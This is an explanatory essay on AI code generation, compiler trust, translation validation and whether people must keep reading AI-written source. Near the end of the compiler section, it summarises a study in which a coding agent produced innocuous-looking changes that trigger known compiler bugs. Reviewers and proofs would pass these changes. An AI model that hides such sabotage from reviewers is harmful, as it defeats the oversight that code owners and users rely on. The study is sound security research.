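# Why AI that turns plain language into software still writes source code, and when people can stop reviewing it

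## From a request in English to a running program

AI code generation is the use of a language model to write software from a description in ordinary language. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, much of it code, to predict how a text continues. When someone asks for a web page, a payroll calculation or a repair to an existing program, the model almost always produces source code, which is a program in a language people can read, such as Python or C. Processors run machine code, the numeric instructions they are designed to execute, rather than source code. Programmers usually call a file of these instructions a binary. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code or another lower-level form.

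Programmers invented programming languages because machine code is slow for people to write and hard for them to read. A language model may not need the same help, so why does AI still write in languages made for people? And how long will people keep reading what it writes?

### One rule in three forms

Suppose the owner of an online shop types "orders over 100 get 10 percent off". This request is the prompt. The model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The procedure is the same whether the answer is in English or in Python. The result might be this line:

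```python
if total > 100: total = total * 0.9
```

Here `total` is a name for the amount of the order, `>` means "is greater than", and multiplying by 0.9 takes off a tenth.

The English request left several things open, such as whether shipping counts toward the 100 and whether an order of exactly 100 gets the discount. Taken literally, "over 100" excludes that order, though many shop owners who use the phrase would be surprised by that. The Python code has to either exclude or include it. With `>`, the discount starts above 100, and with `>=` it would start at 100.

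Next comes the translation. Python takes a roundabout route: the standard version of the language compiles the line into an intermediate form called bytecode, and a second program, the interpreter, carries the bytecode out. To see machine code for the rule itself, it is easier to imagine the same rule written in C, with the total as a whole number, and compiled for x86, the family of instructions that Intel and AMD processors run. The part that decides who gets the discount could look like this:

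```
83 F8 64    cmp eax, 100    compare the total with 100
7F 01       jg  discount    if it is greater, jump to the discount
C3          ret             otherwise stop and leave the total alone
```

The left column is the machine code, six bytes written in hexadecimal, where 64 stands for 100. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255. The middle column gives the same instructions in assembly language, which replaces the numbers with short words. The word `eax` names a register, one of the slots inside the processor that hold values during a calculation. The 01 after 7F is the length of the jump, so the processor skips one byte, the C3, and continues with the instructions that take off 10 percent.

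If the owner meant "100 or more", the program needs a different jump instruction. Intel's *Instruction Set Reference* lists 7F as the code for "jump short if greater" and 7D as the code for "jump short if greater or equal". After a comparison, the processor records the outcome in a few one-bit flags. The 7F instruction jumps only if those flags show that the total was not below 100 and not equal to 100. The 7D instruction requires only the first condition. The new rule is therefore 83 F8 64 7D 01 C3, which differs from the old one by a single bit in the fourth byte.

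The change in the Python is also small, just one extra character, but a shop owner who has never programmed can probably work out `>=` from school arithmetic, which is no help with 7D. A large binary also has many millions of bytes, and a 7F among them may be a jump instruction, the length of some other jump, or part of a price. Tools called disassemblers turn bytes back into assembly language, which recovers the `jg`. They usually cannot recover the name `total`, because the compiler leaves it out as unnecessary.

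### Ways of checking the program

The easiest way to find out whether the shop got the program it wanted is to try it. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. For example, an order of 150 should cost 135, and an order of 50 should still cost 50. Both versions of the discount pass these two tests. They give different results only for an order of exactly 100, so testing reveals the difference only if someone thinks to try that amount.

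A specification states what a program must do. The owner's sentence is a loose specification. A formal specification is one that a machine can check a program against. For the discount, the rule would be, in a suitable notation, that for every total *t* the customer pays 0.9*t* if *t* is greater than 100 and *t* otherwise. This rule covers every possible order, but it is still wrong if the owner wrote "greater than 100" and meant "100 or more".

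Human review means that a person reads a code change before it is accepted. Running the program or looking at a list of passed tests does not count. Most software teams organize review around the pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the codebase, the shared code that the team maintains. The reviewer sees which lines the change adds and removes, comments on them, then approves the change or sends it back. A reviewer of the discount would see `total > 100` and might ask the owner whether an order of exactly 100 should get the discount.

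### From chatbots to coding agents

A few years ago a person did most of the work between prompt and program by hand. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traces the change. With the chatbots of 2023 to 2025, people generated short snippets and copied them into a text editor. Later systems wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files, and the current ones also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. A coding agent here means a language model that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little supervision. Given the discount request, it would search the shop's codebase for the place that adds up orders, edit that file, write a test, run it, use any error message to try again, and open a pull request, which may be all that the person who asked sees.

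Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers did. Anthropic judged success on evidence such as passing tests or committed work (changes saved to a project's history), so the result does not show that anyone had read the code. Many of these users presumably could not have judged it line by line.

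### How much code AI now writes

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was released as a research preview in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company suspected that even this was somewhat high.

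The share depends heavily on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put it at 90 percent or more, but that estimate included scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, drew the same distinction in October 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It estimated the share at around 50 percent for merged lines, and closer to 90 percent only when counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once. If the two counts of merged code are roughly comparable, the share rose from about half to more than 80 percent in about seven months.

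Anthropic filed an amended prospectus for its stock market listing on November 2, 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports the newer figures, which are that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September and that the average daily volume of code per engineer from July through September was more than 45 times that of 2024. According to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), the company stressed that this measures volume and does not imply an equal gain in engineering productivity. That caution seems right, because a difference in counting may explain part of so steep a rise, from eight times to 45 times within one quarter.

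Google's figure is lower but comparable. Its *Cloud Next '26* (2026), published in April, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75 percent, up from 50 percent the previous fall, and added that engineers approve this code. Both companies sell AI coding tools, so they have some reason to favor large numbers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that nobody has a proper measurement for the whole industry. The closest substitute it offers is a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025.

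In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used differences in when firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. Their data covered 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. Both coding assistants and coding agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. For agents, Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Anthropic, which also runs an automated Claude reviewer over proposed changes, likewise reports that human review has become a new bottleneck. This is direct evidence that reviewing code takes time and effort, and that it takes more as the volume of code grows. It is much weaker evidence of what a firm would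 lose by reviewing less, since some of the extra comments and revisions presumably caught real faults.

### Two questions that come apart

People who argue about the future of source code often treat two questions as one: what form an AI's output should take (source code, machine code or something in between), and whether a person must read that output before anyone relies on it. Answering the second does not necessarily settle the first, because there may be reasons for AI to write source code even if nobody reads it.

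But people don't always read the source code. In what programmers call vibe coding, a person asks for a program, tries it out and keeps it without looking at the code. Professional teams have also moved some way in this direction. Claude writes roughly 90 percent of Claude Code, and the team that maintains it says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). These professionals rely on source code that no one person fully understands, though this is not yet a case of unread code, since a team can review every change without such a model.

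People can inspect machine code. Security analysts routinely do this with malicious software, whose makers seldom supply the source. The work is slow and takes special training, and hardly anyone does it for ordinary programs, because programmers trust compilers to translate by fixed, well-tested rules. But someone with a disassembler and enough patience could find the 7F in the shop's program and see that it should be 7D.

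In *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, the programmer and author Mark Seemann (2026) asks why AI shouldn't generate machine code if no human has to look at the code. He answers that the question assumes readability is a programming language's only benefit. Machine code for one kind of processor does not run on another, whereas a C program can be compiled for many. Some languages also have a type checker, which rejects whole classes of mistakes before the program runs, such as an attempt to use a missing value. Neither benefit depends on a human reader. Seemann admits that type checks cannot catch a misunderstanding about what the customer wanted. They would therefore miss the one about the discount for an order of exactly 100.

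There are five main views on these two questions. The most familiar is that AI writes source code because people must be able to check its work, and that source code will stay for as long as they must. Others expect AI to write machine code directly, since a language designed for human readers is unnecessary once people stop reading it. Some disagree with both and argue that source code would stay even if nobody read it, because it can be compiled for different processors and checked by automatic tools. On review, some think thorough tests and AI reviewers can replace human readers, much as people already rely on testing and long use instead of reading a compiler's output. The most demanding view is that a person can safely stop reading the code only when a machine-checked proof shows that the program meets its formal specification.

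## Why programmers stopped reading what compilers produce

Hardly anyone reads what a compiler produces, and people who want to stop reading AI-written code can cite this as a precedent. How good a precedent it is depends on why programmers came to trust compilers.

### FORTRAN and the doubts about speed

Before 1954 programmers wrote almost everything in machine code or assembly language. John Backus led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, an early programming language for scientists, and its compiler. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he recalls that programmers saw their work as a creative art and doubted that a machine could do it well. The doubts he reports were largely about speed and hardly ever about wrong translations. Earlier systems for "automatic programming" had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, and most customers who heard the team's plans did not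 believe that FORTRAN would produce efficient programs. The team feared that customers would reject the compiler if an ordinary scientific program ran only half as fast as a hand-coded version.

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, presented by Backus, Beeber and colleagues in February 1957, describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, so the programmer studied them, traced the mistake to one statement, rewrote it and compiled the program again, which gave correct results. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. The compiler's inventors chose this example themselves, and they admit that such cases seldom measure a system well. But it does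 show that the programmer looked for the error in the FORTRAN.

Programmers could ask the compiler for an assembly-language version of its output. Backus writes that the code would startle those who studied it. The compiler moved calculations out of loops, rearranged formulas beyond recognition and added jumps that matched no statement in the source. The results often astonished even the team, although whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler could work out what had happened. The output was therefore a poor place for programmers to look for their own mistakes. In its 1954 report, the team had already suggested checking the source by "independently recreating the specifications for a problem from its FORTRAN formulation", which is similar to what a code reviewer does today.

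Customers adopted the FORTRAN compiler while it still had bugs. IBM distributed it in April 1957, and customers across the country reported bugs by telegram, letter and phone until late that summer. The team sent correction cards to every installation. A year after the release, more than half of 26 surveyed computer centers used FORTRAN for over half of their problems. By the fall of 1958, it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for about 66 computers. These figures measure use, so some customers may still have been reading the compiler's output, but presumably few had time to read much of it.

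### What counts as a correct translation

People want a compiler to guarantee semantic preservation, which means that the translated program behaves only in ways the original program allows. Leroy (2009) defines this precisely in *A formally verified compiler back-end*. Let S be the source program and C the compiled code. A behavior B is what an observer can see a program do, such as finish, run forever or fail, together with the inputs it reads and the outputs it writes. The notation S ⇓ B means that S can run with behavior B.

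One could demand that S and C have exactly the same behaviors, but that is too strict. The language C, for instance, leaves open in which order a program works out some parts of a formula, and a compiler has to settle on one order. The compiled code then has fewer possible behaviors than the source, which is fine as long as it has no new ones:

for every B, if C ⇓ B then S ⇓ B.

A narrower version of this rule covers only source programs that cannot "go wrong", for example by dividing by zero. Compilers often delete a calculation whose result the program never uses. If that calculation would have divided by zero, the source program fails but the compiled one does not, and nobody wants to count this as a compiler error. Leroy writes S ≈ C for any of these versions of semantic preservation.

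In the shop example, the source applies the discount when `total > 100`. A compiler that produced 7D instead of 7F would violate S ≈ C, because an order of exactly 100 would also get the discount. But if S doesn't match what the owner meant, a correct translation carries the mistake into C.

There are two ways to guarantee S ≈ C. One is to prove the compiler correct once and for all. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that S ≈ C whenever it compiles S to C. It can refuse to compile some programs, or even all of them, and still count as verified. Leroy's CompCert is a verified compiler for a large subset of C. He wrote most of it in Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof.

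The other way, translation validation, is to check each translation after the compiler has made it. A validator takes S and C and accepts the pair only if it can establish that S ≈ C. No program can decide this for every pair, so a validator has to reject some correct translations. If someone has proved that the validator never accepts a wrong translation, using it with an unverified compiler gives a guarantee as strong as a verified compiler's. This approach saves work when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler.

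In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the part of LLVM, an open-source compiler framework, that generates code for the 64-bit ARM processors in billions of phones. They found 45 miscompilations, where the compiler silently produces wrong code. One involved an instruction that replaces a single byte in a block of 16. If the program gave a position beyond the end of the block, the compiled code overwrote unrelated memory. LLVM's rules allow a meaningless result in this case, but not damage to other data. An ordinary test would have caught the bug only if it had tried such a position and detected the damage, whereas the validator considers every possible input.

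Writing the proofs has taken the most effort, and language models now do some of it. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, had a model fill in the difficult steps of proofs about LLVM's code transformations, while the proof assistant Lean checked the result. Their system proved all 74 valid transformations in the test set correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Each transformation was a single rewriting step, and the test set included only simple kinds of loops, so the results don't yet extend to whole programs.

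### Wrong code from every compiler

Most compilers have no such proof, and people trust them anyway. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-year study of how far that trust was justified. The study's tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, which leave a program without any meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where a compiler may choose among several options. Csmith avoids the undefined kinds and makes sure that its programs' results do not depend on the unspecified ones, so each program has exactly one correct result. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its variables.

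In differential testing, a tester compiles the same program with several compilers, runs each compiled version and compares the checksums they output. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers the majority usually shows which. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance.

Csmith exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler that Yang and colleagues tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, including compilers that companies routinely use for safety-critical systems. One bug would have looked familiar to the shop owner. A short function checked whether 1 is greater than 255, and the version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 translated it into code that returned "true". But such errors were rare. In a run of a million random programs, every GCC release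 they tried produced wrong code for fewer than 0.05 percent of them.

Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that made it produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that first processes the source, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more failures came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which lacked a limit on the size of a number. About six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no wrong code from the proved part, although every other compiler tested had bugs in the corresponding part. Testing was a good way to find gaps in the proof. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

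More recent work has kept finding bugs in mature compilers. Csmith could no longer find many bugs in GCC and LLVM by the time Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson tested them in *CSMITHEDGE*, but loosening Csmith's restrictions still exposed seven new miscompilations, one of them in Microsoft's compiler. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) traces one GCC miscompilation to a code change made in 2006 or earlier. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) counted at least 124 miscompilations that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026, including only those that could plausibly affect Rust programs.

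Younger compilers have the same problem. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports 25 miscompilations in the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Half of those with a known origin had been in the compiler for at least 134 days, and the oldest for about seven years. None of the 25 was rated high or critical in severity, mainly because real programs were unlikely to contain the affected code patterns.

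### Why the errors seldom matter

That last point holds more generally. In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Random testing had found 27 of them, and users or a verification tool had found the other 18. The researchers compiled 309 packages from Debian, a free operating system, with and without each bug. Almost half of the 27 bugs changed the machine code of at least one package, but only in tiny parts of it. When the researchers ran the packages' own tests, the 27 bugs caused two failures in total, and the other 18 caused one.

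Tests can miss things, so Marcozzi and colleagues also examined some of the changed machine code by hand. The changes either made no difference or would have mattered only in very specific circumstances. Tan and colleagues got similar results with 13 Rust programs. A buggy compiler and its repaired version produced identical binaries in 447 of 552 comparisons, and in the other 105 the researchers found no input on which the results differed.

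Compiler errors do so little harm partly because tests run the compiled program. Leroy points out that rigorous testing should therefore expose the compiler's errors along with the programmer's own. If the compiler had caused the wrong results in the 1957 example, the programmer would have seen from the same printout that there was a problem, though finding the cause would have taken longer.

### What the trust rests on

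Programmers, then, never needed a perfect compiler. Their trust has several grounds, and a translator can have some of them without the others.

The source language has a defined meaning. Without it, S ≈ C would mean nothing, and nobody could say whether a given output was a bug or a matter of taste. The definitions do have gaps. Even-Mendoza and colleagues give the example of a C program that squares 1,000,000 and prints "Overflow!" if the result is negative. The square is too large for the 32 bits available, and C doesn't define what happens then. Whether the message appears depends on the compiler's settings, and both outcomes are correct. Such gaps are exceptions in C, listed in the standard, but they are normal in an English request like the shop owner's. There is no S against which anyone could check how a language model fills them.

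Compiler bugs are rare, and people can reproduce them. A programmer who suspects the compiler can cut the program down to a few lines that still go wrong and send these to the compiler's developers, who can reproduce the bug themselves. Once they fix it, the correction reaches every user, as the correction cards did in 1957.

A great many people use the same compiler, and the more code they put through it, the sooner someone runs into its remaining errors. Cloudflare's *How we found a bug in Go's arm64 compiler* (2025) describes a rare error in a compiler for the language Go. The company found it because its network handles 84 million web requests per second, and at that scale even the rarest bugs show up often. A compiler's record of use is evidence only about code similar to what it has already compiled. Yang and colleagues warn that people who stray from well-tested paths, for instance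 by generating code automatically, can meet compiler bugs quite often. A program that an AI has just written for one shop has no such record, even if millions of people use the same model, because those people have tried out other programs.

A compiler's output can also be compared with other output, usually from another compiler for the same language or from the same compiler with its optimizations turned off. The comparison is informative because unrelated compilers seem to fail independently. Yang and colleagues never saw two of them produce the same wrong result for a Csmith program, which they suspect is because the compilers use very different internal representations of the code. Software in general does not show this independence. They cite an earlier experiment in which programs written separately for the same task shared a substantial number of errors.

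This list omits determinism because it is not enough to justify trust. People often name it first, arguing that a compiler gives the same output for the same input, while a language model picks its tokens partly at random. But Ubuntu's GCC made the same mistake about 1 and 255 every time, at every optimization level. A language model that always chose the most probable token could just as reliably misread "over 100".

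Determinism isn't strictly necessary either. A verified validator accepts C only if S ≈ C, so C can come from a compiler, a person or a language model whose output varies from run to run. Similarly, in the work by Liao and colleagues, the model may need several attempts at a proof, and Lean rejects the bad ones. Even the first FORTRAN compiler, as Backus describes it, used a random simulation of the program to estimate which parts would run most often. It assigned registers based on that estimate, so an unlucky estimate could make the program slower but not incorrect.

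Determinism makes a compiler's errors reproducible, which matters a great deal when trust comes from experience. According to Berger and colleagues, safety-critical projects usually keep one compiler version for the whole life of a product. Engineers prefer a compiler whose flaws and workarounds they know, even if newer versions have fewer flaws. That strategy would make little sense if the flaws changed from one run to the next.

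### Where experts still read the output

Some people have never stopped reading compiled code. According to Leroy, engineers in the safety-critical industry test the compiled program even more heavily, switch optimizations off and, in extreme cases, review the assembly code by hand. They do this because a single miscompilation could undo the guarantees they established for the source code.

Cryptographers have a different reason to check what a compiler produces. If a program's running time depends on a secret key, an attacker who measures that time may be able to work out part of the key. Suppose a program must select one of two values according to a secret bit. An ordinary `if` can make the processor branch to different instructions, which can take different amounts of time. Careful programmers therefore write constant-time code, which combines both values with bit arithmetic so that the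 same instructions run in either case. A compiler may recognize that this arithmetic selects a value and replace it with a branch.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for such cases by compiling eight widely used cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures with many versions of GCC and LLVM. They ran each algorithm with different secret keys and compared the sequences of instructions and memory accesses. In 44,604 experiments, they found compiler-introduced leaks on every architecture and at every optimization level, including in source code that its developers had formally verified to be leak-free. Not every leak lets an attacker recover a key, and the most common processors fared better.

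None of this violates semantic preservation, because the compiled program computes the right value and running time is not one of the behaviors that S ≈ C covers. The makers of these libraries compromise by writing the source defensively and occasionally spot-checking the binaries. Writing assembly by hand would give them more control, but they would have to rewrite it for every kind of processor.

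### What a compiler can hide

All of this assumes that a compiler's errors are accidents. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed what can happen if they are deliberate. He started from the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so people use the existing compiler to compile the next one.

He added a few lines to the compiler's source to recognize the Unix login program and make it accept a password known only to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice these lines, so he added a second piece that recognizes the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces during compilation. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted both pieces from the source. From then on the source was clean, but each new compiler built from it with that binary contained both pieces, and each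 login program compiled had the back door.

Thompson concluded that you cannot trust "code that you did not totally create yourself", and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. One partial defense is a project called Reproducible Builds, which lets several parties compile the same source separately and check that their binaries are identical. This can expose tampering by one of them, but not a back door in a compiler they all use. It also requires compilation to be deterministic, because otherwise the binaries would differ even if nobody had tampered with them.

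Tan and colleagues describe an attack that exploits ordinary compiler bugs, so nobody has to tamper with the compiler. They studied systems that produce a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, so that other people can rely on the result without rerunning the program. The proof is about the binary, so if the compiler mistranslates the source, the proof is still valid but applies to a program that nobody meant to write. They gave a coding agent 20 such projects and a list of known compiler bugs, and asked for harmless-looking changes that would trigger one. The agent succeeded in 11 of the 20, at about $40 per project.

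One of the changes gave a photo editor a faster way to adjust brightness, and its source code was correct for every input. But after compilation with the affected version of LLVM, a request to darken a picture by the maximum amount returned the original picture, which the system would have certified as the darkened one. Even a fully careful reviewer would have been right to approve the change, and a formal proof that the source was correct would have succeeded too. Tan and colleagues advise such projects to keep track of the compiler's known bugs and to treat the compiler as part of their trusted base, the parts that must be right because nothing else checks them.

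## The view that source code stays because people must check it

A request in English lacks the defined meaning that lets people judge a compiler's translations. The most familiar explanation of why AI writes source code starts from this difference:

1. A request in English does not settle which program the person wants.
2. The program that the model writes may therefore be the wrong one.
3. So before anyone relies on the program, someone has to compare it with what the person wanted.
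4. People can do this by reading source code, but hardly at all by reading machine code.

If all four premises hold, AI should keep writing source code for as long as people need to check its programs.

Modular, the company behind the programming language Mojo, gave an early version of this argument in an essay on whether programming languages still matter when AI writes the code. The essay describes three jobs for a language. A language lets a person tell a computer what to do, and it lets people on a team tell each other what a program does. Code-generating AI adds a third job, "computer to human", in which the model writes the code and a person reads it before approving it. Modular asks whether readers would ship an AI-written app that handles purchases without checking in the source that it bills customers correctly. It dismisses the idea of models writing machine code directly, because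 "few people want to read, review, and validate machine code". Modular was promoting Mojo, then a new language, and it ends the essay by recommending it.

Modular's position has shifted a little since the earlier essay. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026) puts more weight on stating intentions clearly and on testing the results. He tells the company's staff to adopt AI aggressively, but says the work they produce with it must be "understood, validated, and owned just as deeply as work written by hand".

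### The discount as a test case

"Orders over 100 get 10 percent off" fits at least two programs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define when this kind of looseness matters. Let I and I′ be two plausible interpretations of a request, and let F_I(x) be the output that interpretation I calls for on input x. The request is ambiguous if, for some such pair, there is an x with

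F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x).

In the discount example, that x is 100, which gives a price of 100 under one interpretation and 90 under the other. The researchers made ambiguous versions of 1,304 small programming tasks and found that models often wrote programs that behaved differently for the same request. For example, when asked for items "filtered by" a threshold, a model could keep the items above it or remove them.

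A model could ask instead of guessing. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and told six models to ask a question if anything was unclear and otherwise to write the program. Some problems no longer specified whether the endpoints of a range are included, which is the detail missing from "over 100". All six models wrote far fewer correct programs when details were missing, and giving them the right questions with the answers made up much of the loss. But the models often failed to ask those questions themselves. Letting them reason for longer improved their code much more than their ability to notice gaps. An agent in a real codebase has clues that these problems lack. For example, if the shop's other discounts all use `>=`, it can follow them. Still, the second premise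 is only that the model may choose wrongly, and that seems safe to assume.

How much checking a program needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An order of exactly 100 is presumably rare, and each one would cost somebody 10. In *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, the language engineer Tomassetti gives the example of a simple marketing website with no sensitive data. The site's owner can open it in a browser, click around and decide whether it is good enough. The owner is comparing the site with what they wanted, so the third premise holds, but nobody has read any code. The shop owner could also test the program without reading code, by entering an order of 100.

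Reading has one clear advantage here, because someone who sees `total > 100` may notice the boundary without having thought to test it. Most readers wouldn't notice it from the 7F in the machine code. But a reviewer can learn only what the program does by reading it, and usually only the owner can say whether that is what they wanted.

Source code also makes checking easier only for each line, not for the volume of code. Tomassetti describes a "review cliff", where twenty lines of prompt produce five thousand lines of code faster than anyone can responsibly understand them. Even if reviewers do well in practice, the fourth premise doesn't settle whether reading is the best way to make the comparison. Source code is easier to read than machine code, but if tests or a proof can make the comparison instead, the premise doesn't show that anyone needs source code.

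### Three differences from a compiler

Evan Sultanik of the security company Trail of Bits met several people at a conference who expected programmers to stop looking at code soon. They compared the change to the move from assembly language to C, which some established programmers also resisted. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025), Sultanik replies that the comparison ignores determinism and "semantic guarantees". A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the program it translates, but a language model doesn't guarantee that.

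This reply combines three separate differences: a model's output varies, its input is often ambiguous, and nothing defines a correct translation.

#### The output varies

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical answers, but in practice they often don't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

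The cause was rounding. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. A tiny difference is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, fixing the order increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. Varying output therefore has a known engineering solution, at least for a fixed model and a fixed prompt.

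Coding agents' results also vary between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by agents at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects, running each setup ten times without changing anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the share of problems solved varied across these runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

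In *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, Loukides (2024) points out that programmers keep rewording their prompts and companies keep updating their models. Either change can produce a completely different program, even if a model always gives the same output for the same prompt. He borrows a phrase from the programmer Kevlin Henney, who calls high-level languages a "repository of determinism", meaning the layer that determines what the computer will do. This is a good reason to save a program instead of regenerating it from the prompt each time, but a saved binary would stay the same just as reliably as saved source code. Loukides's argument for keeping source code therefore also depends on people being able to read C or Python and understand what it does.

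The best recent evidence on consistency comes from outside programming. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. Getting a whole group right four times in a row takes 16 correct answers, and the researchers estimated that the same five models would do this 86 percent of the time on average.

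These are not coding tasks, and the figures are weak evidence of how often a model gets code wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, more than half of the questions include an image, and the models could not use tools. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The pattern of the errors does carry over. If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The real figure is much higher because the mistakes are concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, scored 97.8 percent on one try and 97.9 percent when one correct answer in four tries was enough, so nearly all of its errors were on questions it got wrong every time.

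Determinism would leave such errors in place, and it could make them harder to find. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* includes a small theorem that explains why. For a given request, let E be the chance that a program from the model gives the wrong output on a random input. Let D be the chance that two programs, generated separately for the same request, give different outputs. When two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong, and the chance of that is at most E + E. So, as *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) proves,

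D ≤ 2E.

If pairs of discount programs disagreed on 4 percent of orders, the error rate would have to be at least 2 percent, because at least one program is wrong whenever two disagree. A reviewer could work this out without knowing the right prices. But a model that writes `>` every time has a disagreement rate of zero whatever its error rate, so removing the variation would remove the evidence of a mistake without correcting it.

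#### The input is ambiguous

A repeatable model would interpret "over 100" the same way for every shop owner, including those who meant something else. Sultanik gives the example of a request to "fix the authentication bug". The person typing it doesn't say which login system they mean, what is wrong with it, or what attacks it has to withstand, because they assume the model has this information. Asking questions can fill such gaps one at a time, as long as somebody notices them.

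#### Nothing defines a correct translation

Sultanik also tried a request that looks unambiguous. He gave three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, this C function and asked for a translation into Python:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three wrote the same thing:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

The two functions agree for almost every input, and none of the models detected the difference. On most machines, the largest number a C `int` can hold is 2,147,483,647. Given that number, the Python function returns 2,147,483,648, because whole numbers in Python can grow as large as memory allows. In C, such an overflow has no defined result, so the program might wrap around to the most negative number, crash, or do something else.

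The translation is correct by the usual standard for compilers, which ignores inputs on which the source program has no defined behavior. On all other inputs, the Python gives the same answer as the C. But the original programmer may have seen that the compiled code wraps around and relied on this elsewhere. A faithful translation would then have to return `(n + 1 + 2**31) % 2**32 - 2**31`. Another programmer might prefer the Python version to stop with an error. Sultanik concludes that no model can translate the function exactly without information about what its author expected.

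The example is therefore weaker evidence that the models made a mistake than he suggests, but it is good evidence that "translate this into Python" has no agreed standard of correctness, even when the input is precise code. All three models gave the same answer, so varying output doesn't explain the result.

The discount has the same problem. Suppose the owner clarifies that the total must be strictly greater than 100, not counting shipping. That still leaves open how to round a price of 90.909, whether gift cards count, and whether the program may keep a record of who got the discount. Unlike the gaps in C, these are not listed in any standard.

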